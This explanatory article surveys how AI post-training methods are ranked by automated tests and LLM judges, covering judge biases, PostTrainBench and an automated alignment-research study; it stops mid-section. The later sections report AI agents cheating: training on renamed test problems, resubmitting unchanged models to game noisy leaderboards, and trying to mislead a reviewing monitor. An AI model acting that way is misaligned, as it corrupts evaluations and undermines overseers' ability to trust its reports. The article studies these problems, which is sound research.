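# Automated evaluation of AI training methods and self-preference in AI judges

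## How training methods are scored, and where a judge's bias can enter

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a training method is a procedure for adjusting them, together with the data the procedure uses. The methods that researchers most often compare belong to post-training, which covers all training after the model has learned to predict text. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of post-training as turning a text-completion model into a useful AI assistant. Dozens of methods exist for doing this, and researchers increasingly compare them by training a model with each one, running the resulting models through automated tests, and ranking the methods by score. Often the scorer is itself a language model. Researchers disagree about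 whether such scores can rank training methods objectively, and about whether AI scorers favour models, text or methods of their own kind.

### The main training methods

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, names supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as the key components of current post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. A person or another model writes an answer to each prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. The method needs no separate model to score responses, as Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models*, but its results can only be as good as its examples.

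Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher predicted rewards. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward can come from that check instead of human rankings.

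Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from similar human choices but drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. If a model maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the reward of an answer equals β · log(new probability / old probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β sets the size of the penalty. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the probability ratio can replace the reward model.

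### From trained model to score

Ranking a training method takes four steps. The method produces a trained model, the model produces outputs, a scorer turns the outputs into numbers, and a rule turns the numbers into an order. Choices at any step can change the ranking, including the randomness setting used when the model writes its answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that at high randomness, the quality of their PPO model's summaries could fall to the level of the untrained base model, while DPO's declined much less.

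The simplest scorer is an exact check, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions, is scored this way. Exact checks take little computation, are repeatable, and don't involve a judge whose preferences could bias the score. However, the score can depend on which answer formats the program accepts. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, scored one small model at 10.7% on GSM8K when the answer had to appear in the prescribed form, and at 62.9% when the program accepted it anywhere in the response.

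Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer, so researchers often evaluate the responses with a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare other models' outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Either format can include a reference solution, which in mathematics reduced the number of trials where GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20. A later refinement is the rubric, a list of yes/no criteria ("states the correct dose", "mentions the main side effect") that the judge checks one at a time. The score is the share of criteria met.

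Judges are also affected by things unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Those were early models, but *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) still reported that 55% of verdicts reversed in a panel of four open-weight model families. The usual precaution is to ask the judge in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie.

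A judged test has more places for bias to enter than an exact check does. Feuer and colleagues list the judge's unstated preferences, the instructions it receives, and the baseline answer it compares each model against. The instructions alone can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from the same two models, one trained with DPO and one with PPO, under two prompts. When the prompt asked only which summary better captured the important points, DPO won 47% of the time. When it also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54%. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time. None of these margins is large, but GPT-4 favored PPO under the first prompt and DPO under the second.

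A simulated audit is the most elaborate scoring method. One AI model, the auditor, stages conversations or tasks for a target model, playing the user and faking the results of any tools the target calls. A judge then reads the transcripts and scores the behaviour, for instance for deception or for cooperation with harmful requests. The best-known tool for this is Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run with 181 scenarios and two auditor models, which gives 362 transcripts for each target. Judges from three developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) each scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, because they depend on how many scenarios tempt the target into the behaviour being scored. The target may also recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use, a weakness that mathematics tests mostly lack.

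The developer of the target in such a test may also have built the auditor and the judge. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it later handed the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that others would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, keeps the same three roles of auditor, target and judge. The handover makes the tool's ownership neutral, but whoever runs an audit still has to choose some company's model as the judge.

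### From scores to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. With many models, researchers usually convert wins into a single strength score with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

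Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 60 of 90 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 6/(6+3) is two thirds and 3/(3+1) is 75%. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons, although nobody has compared the two. This assumes that strength is a single quantity and that preferences line up along it. Feuer and colleagues object that preferences between texts need not do so, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Reward models and DPO use the same formula to turn human choices into a training signal.

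To find out whether two tests agree, researchers compute a rank correlation. Spearman's version is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two positions. Say a judge ranks four methods P, Q, R, S and human raters rank them Q, P, R, S. Two methods are each one place off, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. That sounds reassuring. Yet the two rankings disagree about the winner, which is what a developer choosing a method most needs to know.

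### A better model or a better method

Training methods are harder to compare than finished models, because a model's performance depends not only on the method but also on its size, its data, the computing power used to train it and the skill of the people who tuned it. Published results rarely separate these factors. Li complains that each new method is presented with its own base models, datasets and tests, so readers cannot rank methods by comparing results from different papers.

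A fair comparison therefore starts every method from the same base model, with the same data and the same amount of computation. This is hard to achieve. In InstructGPT, for example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was applied after supervised fine-tuning, and for the largest model it took about twelve times as much computation as the fine-tuning, according to figures Türkoğlu reports. Li's own study comes close to the ideal, with about 240 training runs in one codebase, using one model family and one optimiser. However, its supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions, while DPO and its relatives used pairs of answers that the model had generated itself, so the data differed somewhat.

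A fair comparison also requires equal tuning effort. Settings that suit one method, such as its learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), may work badly for another, so giving all methods identical settings can be as unfair as tuning only the favourite. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) illustrates the problem with two network designs rather than two training methods. One design's advantage depended partly on a learning rate chosen separately for each, and the study concludes that a fair comparison needs a matched search for good settings in both designs.

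The last requirement is to repeat each training run, because chance affects the result. For instance, the order of the examples is random, and is set by a number called the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times with the same recipe, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. They calculated that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs per recipe, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. They did not have the resources for that many runs.

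Some experiments are less noisy. Li's repeated runs of supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. But researchers have to measure the noise to know how large it is, and the measurement can go wrong. Li discovered that a software fault had made supposedly independent runs identical, and had to repeat some of them.

Short tests also add noise. *AIME 2024*, a popular mathematics competition test, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about three points, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes. When that study ran nine trained models 20 times each without retraining them, scores on the test varied by up to 15 points.

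### Who wrote the text, and who supplied the data

All of these problems would exist even if the judge were impartial. Favouritism is a further problem, and its several forms differ in how the judge is connected to the text it is evaluating.

| Bias | Who wrote the judged text | Who supplied the writer's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge itself | Anyone |
| Family preference | A model from the same developer or model line as the judge | Anyone |
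| Preference leakage | Another model, possibly from an unrelated developer | The judge, or a relative of the judge |

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "preference leakage" in a paper of the same name. It involves a generator model that writes training data, a student model that learns from the data, and a judge model that scores the student. The generator and judge are related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other (by further training or by learning from its outputs), or if they belong to the same family. Leakage occurs when a related judge scores the student higher than an unrelated judge would, given that both are equally good at recognising quality. The suspected cause is that the student picks up the generator's style, format and wording, which the related judge favours.

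In all three cases, the bias is the support beyond what the quality of the answers justifies. A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right if they are the best ones. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the candidate fixed and change the judge, to test whether a family's answers do better with the judge from that family than with the others. The more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families, mostly measured how good each family was.

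Preference leakage seems the most troublesome of the three when ranking methods. If two methods start from the same base model, a judge's preference for that model's family should help both about equally. But their training data may differ. One method may use answers written by people while the other uses answers from a commercial model, which is also a natural choice of judge because it is among the strongest available.

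### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory trains two copies of one base model. Method X uses answers written by people, and method Y uses answers written by a commercial model, J. The laboratory runs both trained models on 1,000 prompts and uses J to pick the better answer each time. A perfect judge would pick X's answer on 520 prompts and Y's on 480, so X is the better method. But J picks Y's answer on 50 of the prompts where X's is better. This raises Y's total from 480 to 530, or by five percentage points, and the laboratory adopts Y.

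J is a reasonably good judge by ordinary standards. If those 50 verdicts are its only mistakes, it agrees with the perfect referee on 95% of prompts, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters just over 80% of the time. The mistakes do harm because they all favour Y. If 25 had favoured X and 25 had favoured Y, the tally would have stayed at 520 to 480. A five-point bias is plausible, since Awuni and colleagues measured family preference at 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it is enough to overturn any true lead for X smaller than 55 to 45.

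A bigger test would not correct the result for X either. With 1,000 prompts, each share has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a careful reader would treat 53 to 47 as close to a tie. With 10,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to one point but the five-point shift remains, so the laboratory would be confident in the wrong method.

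## The view that automated tests can rank training methods

A score can be wrong about many individual answers and still put training methods in the right order. People who trust automated ranking rely on this and on the low cost of automated tests. Human comparison is slow and expensive, so researchers who depend on it can try only a few methods, while automated tests let them try hundreds. Supporters argue that where success is measurable, testing hundreds of methods and keeping the best will work better than thinking carefully about a few. Researchers also don't have to take the ranking on trust, because they can check it against human raters or a held-out test, which is one that nobody used when developing or choosing the method.

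### Simulated raters in place of people

In *AlpacaFarm*, an early check of automated raters against human ones, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) at Stanford replaced crowdworkers with language models. Their 13 simulated raters were OpenAI models given different prompts and examples. A thousand comparisons cost $12 instead of $300. The simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%).

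Agreement of 65% is not much above the 50% expected by chance, but a win rate averages over many prompts (805 in this case), so mistakes that favour no particular method mostly cancel. Dubois and colleagues therefore tested the ranking itself by running the whole process twice. In the simulated version, they trained models on simulated preferences and had simulated raters score them. The human version used the same training methods, but crowdworkers supplied the preferences and scores. Every method started from LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and every win rate is against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

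| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 (write 1,024 answers, keep the one the reward model scores highest) | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (fine-tune on answers selected that way) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
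| Binary FeedME (fine-tune on the preferred answer of each pair) | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, no further training | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of neighbours, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (Σd² = 4, and 1 − 24/990 ≈ 0.98). Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since almost any judge would put GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA. Without the four systems that the Stanford group did not train, the correlation is still high at 0.94, but it is based on only six systems.

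In the first mismatch, crowdworkers preferred the model given supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, while the simulated raters preferred the one trained on 52,000. Each of these win rates has an error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the disagreement. In the second, crowdworkers put PPO above ChatGPT, while the simulated raters put ChatGPT far ahead. Dubois and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT suffered because they had told it to keep its answers short, and both kinds of rater liked longer answers. They consider neither mismatch serious. The second hardly matters for choosing a training method, because ChatGPT was a finished product and PPO came first among the candidate methods with both sets of raters.

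However, the researchers never had people evaluate two other methods, because those methods did badly during development. DPO, which tied with PPO in simulation, has no human score either. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the simulated raters wrongly rejected a good method, which is the mistake a developer using such a simulator would be least likely to notice.

The experiment also showed that a more consistent rater can give a worse ranking. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with crowdworkers about as often as the pool of 13 did and contradicted itself much less. When it supplied the training preferences, best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Human preferences are noisy, so a reward model trained on them is imperfect, and a method that optimizes too hard for reward eventually produces worse answers. GPT-4's consistent preferences hid this effect.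 The researchers reproduced it by using the whole pool and reversing a random quarter of its judgments during training. Researchers usually report how often a judge agrees with people on single answers, but that agreement doesn't establish that the judge will rank methods as people would.

The simulator was meant for choosing a training method and was poor at producing a finished model. PPO trained on the noisy simulated preferences won only 43% of human comparisons, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from. PPO retrained on human preferences won 55%. The validation also covered only simple, single-turn requests and one base model, and it assumed that the simulated raters were much more capable than the models they rated. A company training the most capable model in the world cannot meet that last condition, though academic researchers usually can.

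### Agents that choose the whole recipe

In AlpacaFarm, people still chose which methods to compare. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) also gives that job to AI agents. Each agent gets one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It can search the web but starts without code or training data. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, medical advice and creative writing. Programs check the answers on five of them, and GPT-5-mini judges the medical and creative writing answers.

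The overall score is an average of the benchmark scores, each weighted in proportion to 1 / (official score − base score). The official scores are those of the same models after post-training by their developers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the official models scored 36.2% and the base models 8.5%, a gap of 27.7 points. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, the gap was 83.5 points. A point gained on GPQA therefore counts about three times as much as one on BFCL.

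Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March, scoring 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official models. Agents beat the official models in a few narrow cases. For instance, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, the agent trained the model only for function calling, while Google trained its version for general use.

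Much of the improvement in March may have come from better formatting. Base models often contain the information needed to answer a question but don't give the answer in the required format, and they scored 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could raise scores from 7.5% to around 30% mostly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers correctly. The order of the leading agents was also uncertain, because the top three scored 23.2, 21.6 and 21.4, with standard deviations of 1 to 2.5 points across three runs.

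Scores rose quickly during the year. In November *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported a score of 39.02 for a team of agents built on GLM-5.2, compared with 36.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.90 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores were higher than format alone might explain, but still well below those of the official models.

Agents can also learn to train models better. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on the records of 350 training experiments, leaving out the poor decisions, and its score rose from 36.56 to 48.24. These scores are not comparable with the official models' 51.1, because the RSI-Prime experiment used a later version of the benchmark, six tasks and a single base model, Qwen3-4B. On the original seven tasks, the official version of that model scores 63.75, according to Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM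 Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a smaller agent, with 35 billion parameters, that overtook GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 after learning from records of training experiments.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes on its *PostTrainBench* page that an agent is free to decide what data to use, how to fine-tune and how to use its computing time. A score therefore reflects the whole recipe and the agent that devised it, not a single training method. It also depends on the software around the agent. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a toolkit of ready-made training procedures, its score rose from 23.21 to 26.94. But without the toolkit, GPT-5.4 had scored 20.2 in the original paper and 19.00 in TrainExplorer's comparison. These differences between laboratories, perhaps due to hardware or to how long the model was allowed to reason, were about as large as the toolkit's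 effect.

PostTrainBench also offers little comparison between training methods. Every agent in the March study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. DPO appeared once, and only Claude agents used any reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Even within one agent's work, it can be hard to tell which choice helped. *TrainExplorer* describes an agent that, in the same experiment, adds worked reasoning to its training data and starts packing several short examples into one long sequence. If the score rises, it is unclear which change caused it. TrainExplorer's agents therefore change only one component at a time. On the smallest base model, their score fell from 37.77 to 34.22 without this rule.

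The ranking also depends on catching agents that cheat. In a later round of the March study, an AI judge flagged 23 cases of newly tested agents using forbidden test data or models. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it trained on test problems after changing only the function names, by adding a suffix. A flagged run gets the untrained model's score, so a missed violation could raise an agent's rank and a false alarm could lower it.

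Later benchmarks try to get closer to practical work. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) adapts PostTrainBench so that an agent must train one model for six benchmarks together, which makes a model specialized for one benchmark less useful. In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) compare agents with human engineers, using models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They focus mainly on training runs that look healthy throughout but produce a model no better than the original. An automated ranking is useful here because falling error on the training data, the usual sign of progress, doesn't reveal this failure.

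### A search for alignment fixes

The strongest evidence for this view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which applied the idea to safety. Anthropic had already used similar agents to work on training strong models under the supervision of weak ones. The new study gave agents ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

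The authors chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. They argue that progress on such problems is limited mainly by researchers' time, which goes into a slow cycle of proposing a method, running it and checking that it works elsewhere without damaging the model. They also consider this research relatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", whereas people may accept an AI system's mistakes on problems where success is hard to recognise.

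The automated researchers in this study are AI agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, that propose training methods, run them and read the scores. Five of them worked in parallel on each failure, after other agents had surveyed the literature. Each automated researcher wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, and a monitoring model checked the code. The researcher then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five could read it. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

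The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model, so a gain could not come simply from imitating Claude. In 74% of the methods, the training data included text the target model had written. The automated researchers knew which benchmarks counted towards their score but never saw the test questions.

### How the study scored a method

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, which the study calls headroom closed:

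closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The baseline is the untrained target model's score, and the optimum is 1. A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the headroom, since it gains 0.2 of a possible 0.4. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the automated researchers tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom closed, which for n benchmarks is the nth root of the product of the fractions.

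Suppose three benchmarks have baselines of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, and two invented methods produce these scores:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average closed | Geometric mean closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, score | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 | | |
| Method A, closed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Method B, score | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | | |
| Method B, closed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

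An ordinary average would rank A first. The geometric mean ranks B first, because A's score is only (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43. If A had failed to improve the third benchmark, its score would have been zero. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because a method that improves every benchmark has probably changed the behaviour itself, while one that improves only some may have taught the model the peculiarities of those tests. Their reasoning is sensible, but the ranking in this example depends on which average is used.

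A method also had to pass a capability check, since a model can become safer simply by becoming less useful. The check used samples from MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any benchmark lay entirely below the original model's interval.

The check was fairly lenient because, with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, it could let through a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under the winning method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The winning method for reward hacking (raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure) lost 10 points in mathematics. The paper's summary describes the methods as preserving general capability, but according to its appendix, the check rules out a collapse and does not show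 that capability is unchanged.

### What the search found

The automated researchers improved the score on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the headroom.

| Alignment failure | Target model | Headroom closed | What the held-out test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Tasks with software tools |
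| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checking summaries against sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions |
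| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Repeated pressure from a user |

The paper acknowledges that these percentages are somewhat inflated. Each is typically the highest of 150 or more noisy scores, and the highest of that many tends to be partly luck. This makes the held-out tests more important. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. Some held-out tests were more similar than others to the tests used for optimisation. For deception, the held-out test was a separate dataset, but for power seeking and privacy it was another part of a benchmark the automated researchers were already optimising. Using several benchmarks was also important, since methods optimised on only one did not generalise.

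The next check was a simulated audit with Petri. The auditor received a description of each failure and invented a new scenario lasting one, three or five turns. The judge then scored the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. For jailbreaks, 1 meant a clear refusal and 8 to 10 meant concrete help with something harmful. The trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so one company's models filled every role except the target.

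Petri was less exposed to selection bias than the held-out benchmark. The researchers had used the held-out results to choose which of the leading methods to audit, but in these ten searches they selected nothing on the basis of Petri. They also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the improvements persisted.

All of these checks mainly compare a winning method with no training at all, which is enough to show that the search finds methods that work. Ranking methods also requires evidence that the first is better than the second and the second better than the tenth. The study has some evidence for this, since Petri results improved when benchmark scores rose. But an extra run on sycophancy, limited to methods that an AI judge considered novel, produced a counterexample. Its winner did at least as well on the benchmarks as the winner of the ordinary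 search, but worse on Petri. For power seeking, the novel method did much better on Petri. Benchmark scores may therefore be good for separating effective methods from useless ones but much less good for ordering the best few.

The leaderboard influenced which training methods the automated researchers used. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they moved from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation when it began to score higher. They explored little on other problems. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique published in 2023. A ranking of 200 methods may therefore consist mostly of variations on one idea.

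### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety research and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea, trained the target model with three random seeds, and scored it the same way as the automated researchers' methods.

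The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the search took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. The automated researchers did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

This supports the argument from scale, but it is weaker evidence of who has better ideas. The automated researchers saw their score on every benchmark after each attempt and could try again, whereas the people submitted an idea and never saw a result. The geometric mean makes this handicap worse, because an idea that helps on two benchmarks and slightly hurts a third scores zero, and a person who could see that result might fix it quickly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.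 The authors accept that the comparison isn't direct, and see it as a case for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks, machines finding promising methods, and people refining them.

Anthropic draws a sharper contrast in its own summary, reporting that the automated researchers close 85% of the headroom on deception and people close 20%. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. The summary gives the automated researchers a 20% advantage over the best human proposal.

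### Training a stronger model

The main experiments used a strong model to train weak ones, but developers may eventually want today's model to help align its more capable successor. The study tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the automated researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the target. That version had received some initial training relevant to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its target, scoring 156 to the early Opus's 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

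Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse, made the target refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

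The result is striking for so little data, but there are reasons not to read it as 65/72 of a full alignment process. Anthropic's production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the Petri score, so that score was no longer the independent check it had been in the small-model experiments. Finally, the researchers kept the training procedure fixed to limit the resources each attempt needed. Sonnet 5 could therefore change only the training data, so strictly speaking the run ranked datasets rather than training methods.

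### Cheating and the authors' own limits

Agents optimizing for a high score may look for ways around the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 read the full record of each of the 1,601 methods, including the agent's written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden step. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None of the flagged methods was reported as a winner.

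The resubmissions required no deception about the method itself. One agent reasoned that it was playing "a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and it was right about the incentive, because any leaderboard that keeps the best of many noisy scores rewards resubmitting the same model. Retesting the leading methods on fresh questions would remove most of that reward.

The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, since Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or report its results selectively.

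The paper lists other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The capability check covered three skills, so a method may have damaged other skills. The human participants may not represent the best alignment researchers, who might produce stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

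The view's supporters can answer several of these objections with more tests, larger samples and longer experiments. They will find it harder to answer the objection that some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. The authors expect that some of these failures could become dangerous in more capable models. An automated researcher has no score to improve until somebody notices the failure and finds a way to measure it.

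## The view that the ranking depends on the test as much as on the method

Most rankings of training methods come from one or two model sizes, a few tests and one way of scoring the answers. Critics accept that a ranking may be correct for that set-up, but object that it often changes with a different model size, task, answer format or scorer. Li, whose study supplies much of the evidence, concludes that "which algorithm is best depends on where you measure". Critics therefore argue that a developer who assumes the ranking holds in general may choose the wrong method.

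### Eight methods at four model sizes

Li's March 2026 study is known as OXRL, after the software that ran every method on identical infrastructure. It compared eight methods on four sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. All the training data came from GSM8K's training problems, and the main score was accuracy on its test problems.

The eight methods include supervised fine-tuning, DPO and three methods related to DPO. IPO replaces DPO's formula with a squared error. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the starting model and compares the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the two answers. SGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes four answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

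| GSM8K score (%), strict format | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO was the weakest method in the table at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. Supervised fine-tuning went the other way. At 1.5B it beat every method except SGRPO, but at 7B it came last and improved the model by only 0.6 points. For the five methods tested at both sizes, the Spearman correlation between the two orders is −0.9, which is nearly an exact reversal. (The table leaves out two other reinforcement learning methods. One of them, CISPO, failed completely and scored 5% at 1.5B, so SimPO was not quite the worst of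 all.)

SGRPO was not tested at 3B or 7B because each run needed two GPUs. It led at 1.5B, but each point gained took about ten times as much computing time as with supervised fine-tuning. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time might reasonably rank supervised fine-tuning above SGRPO.

The 7B runs also differed from the smaller ones in using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. To check whether this had caused the reversal, Li ran three methods at 3B with both LoRA and full-weight training. The scores for supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed by less than two points, and SimPO's didn't change. LoRA is therefore an unlikely cause, although the study has no full-weight runs at 7B to test this directly.

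The choice of method mattered for the kind of problem the models had practised, but hardly at all on other tasks. When the 1.5B models took MATH, a test of 5,000 harder mathematics problems, the gap between the best and worst of five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.54. That is 27 problems, less than the standard error of a single score, so the methods were effectively tied. Li still describes the ranking as inverted here too, because SGRPO fell from first to fourth and SimPO rose from last to second. The methods were also tied on three tests of general reasoning, with averages within 0.3 points of the starting model's.

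### How the program reads the answer

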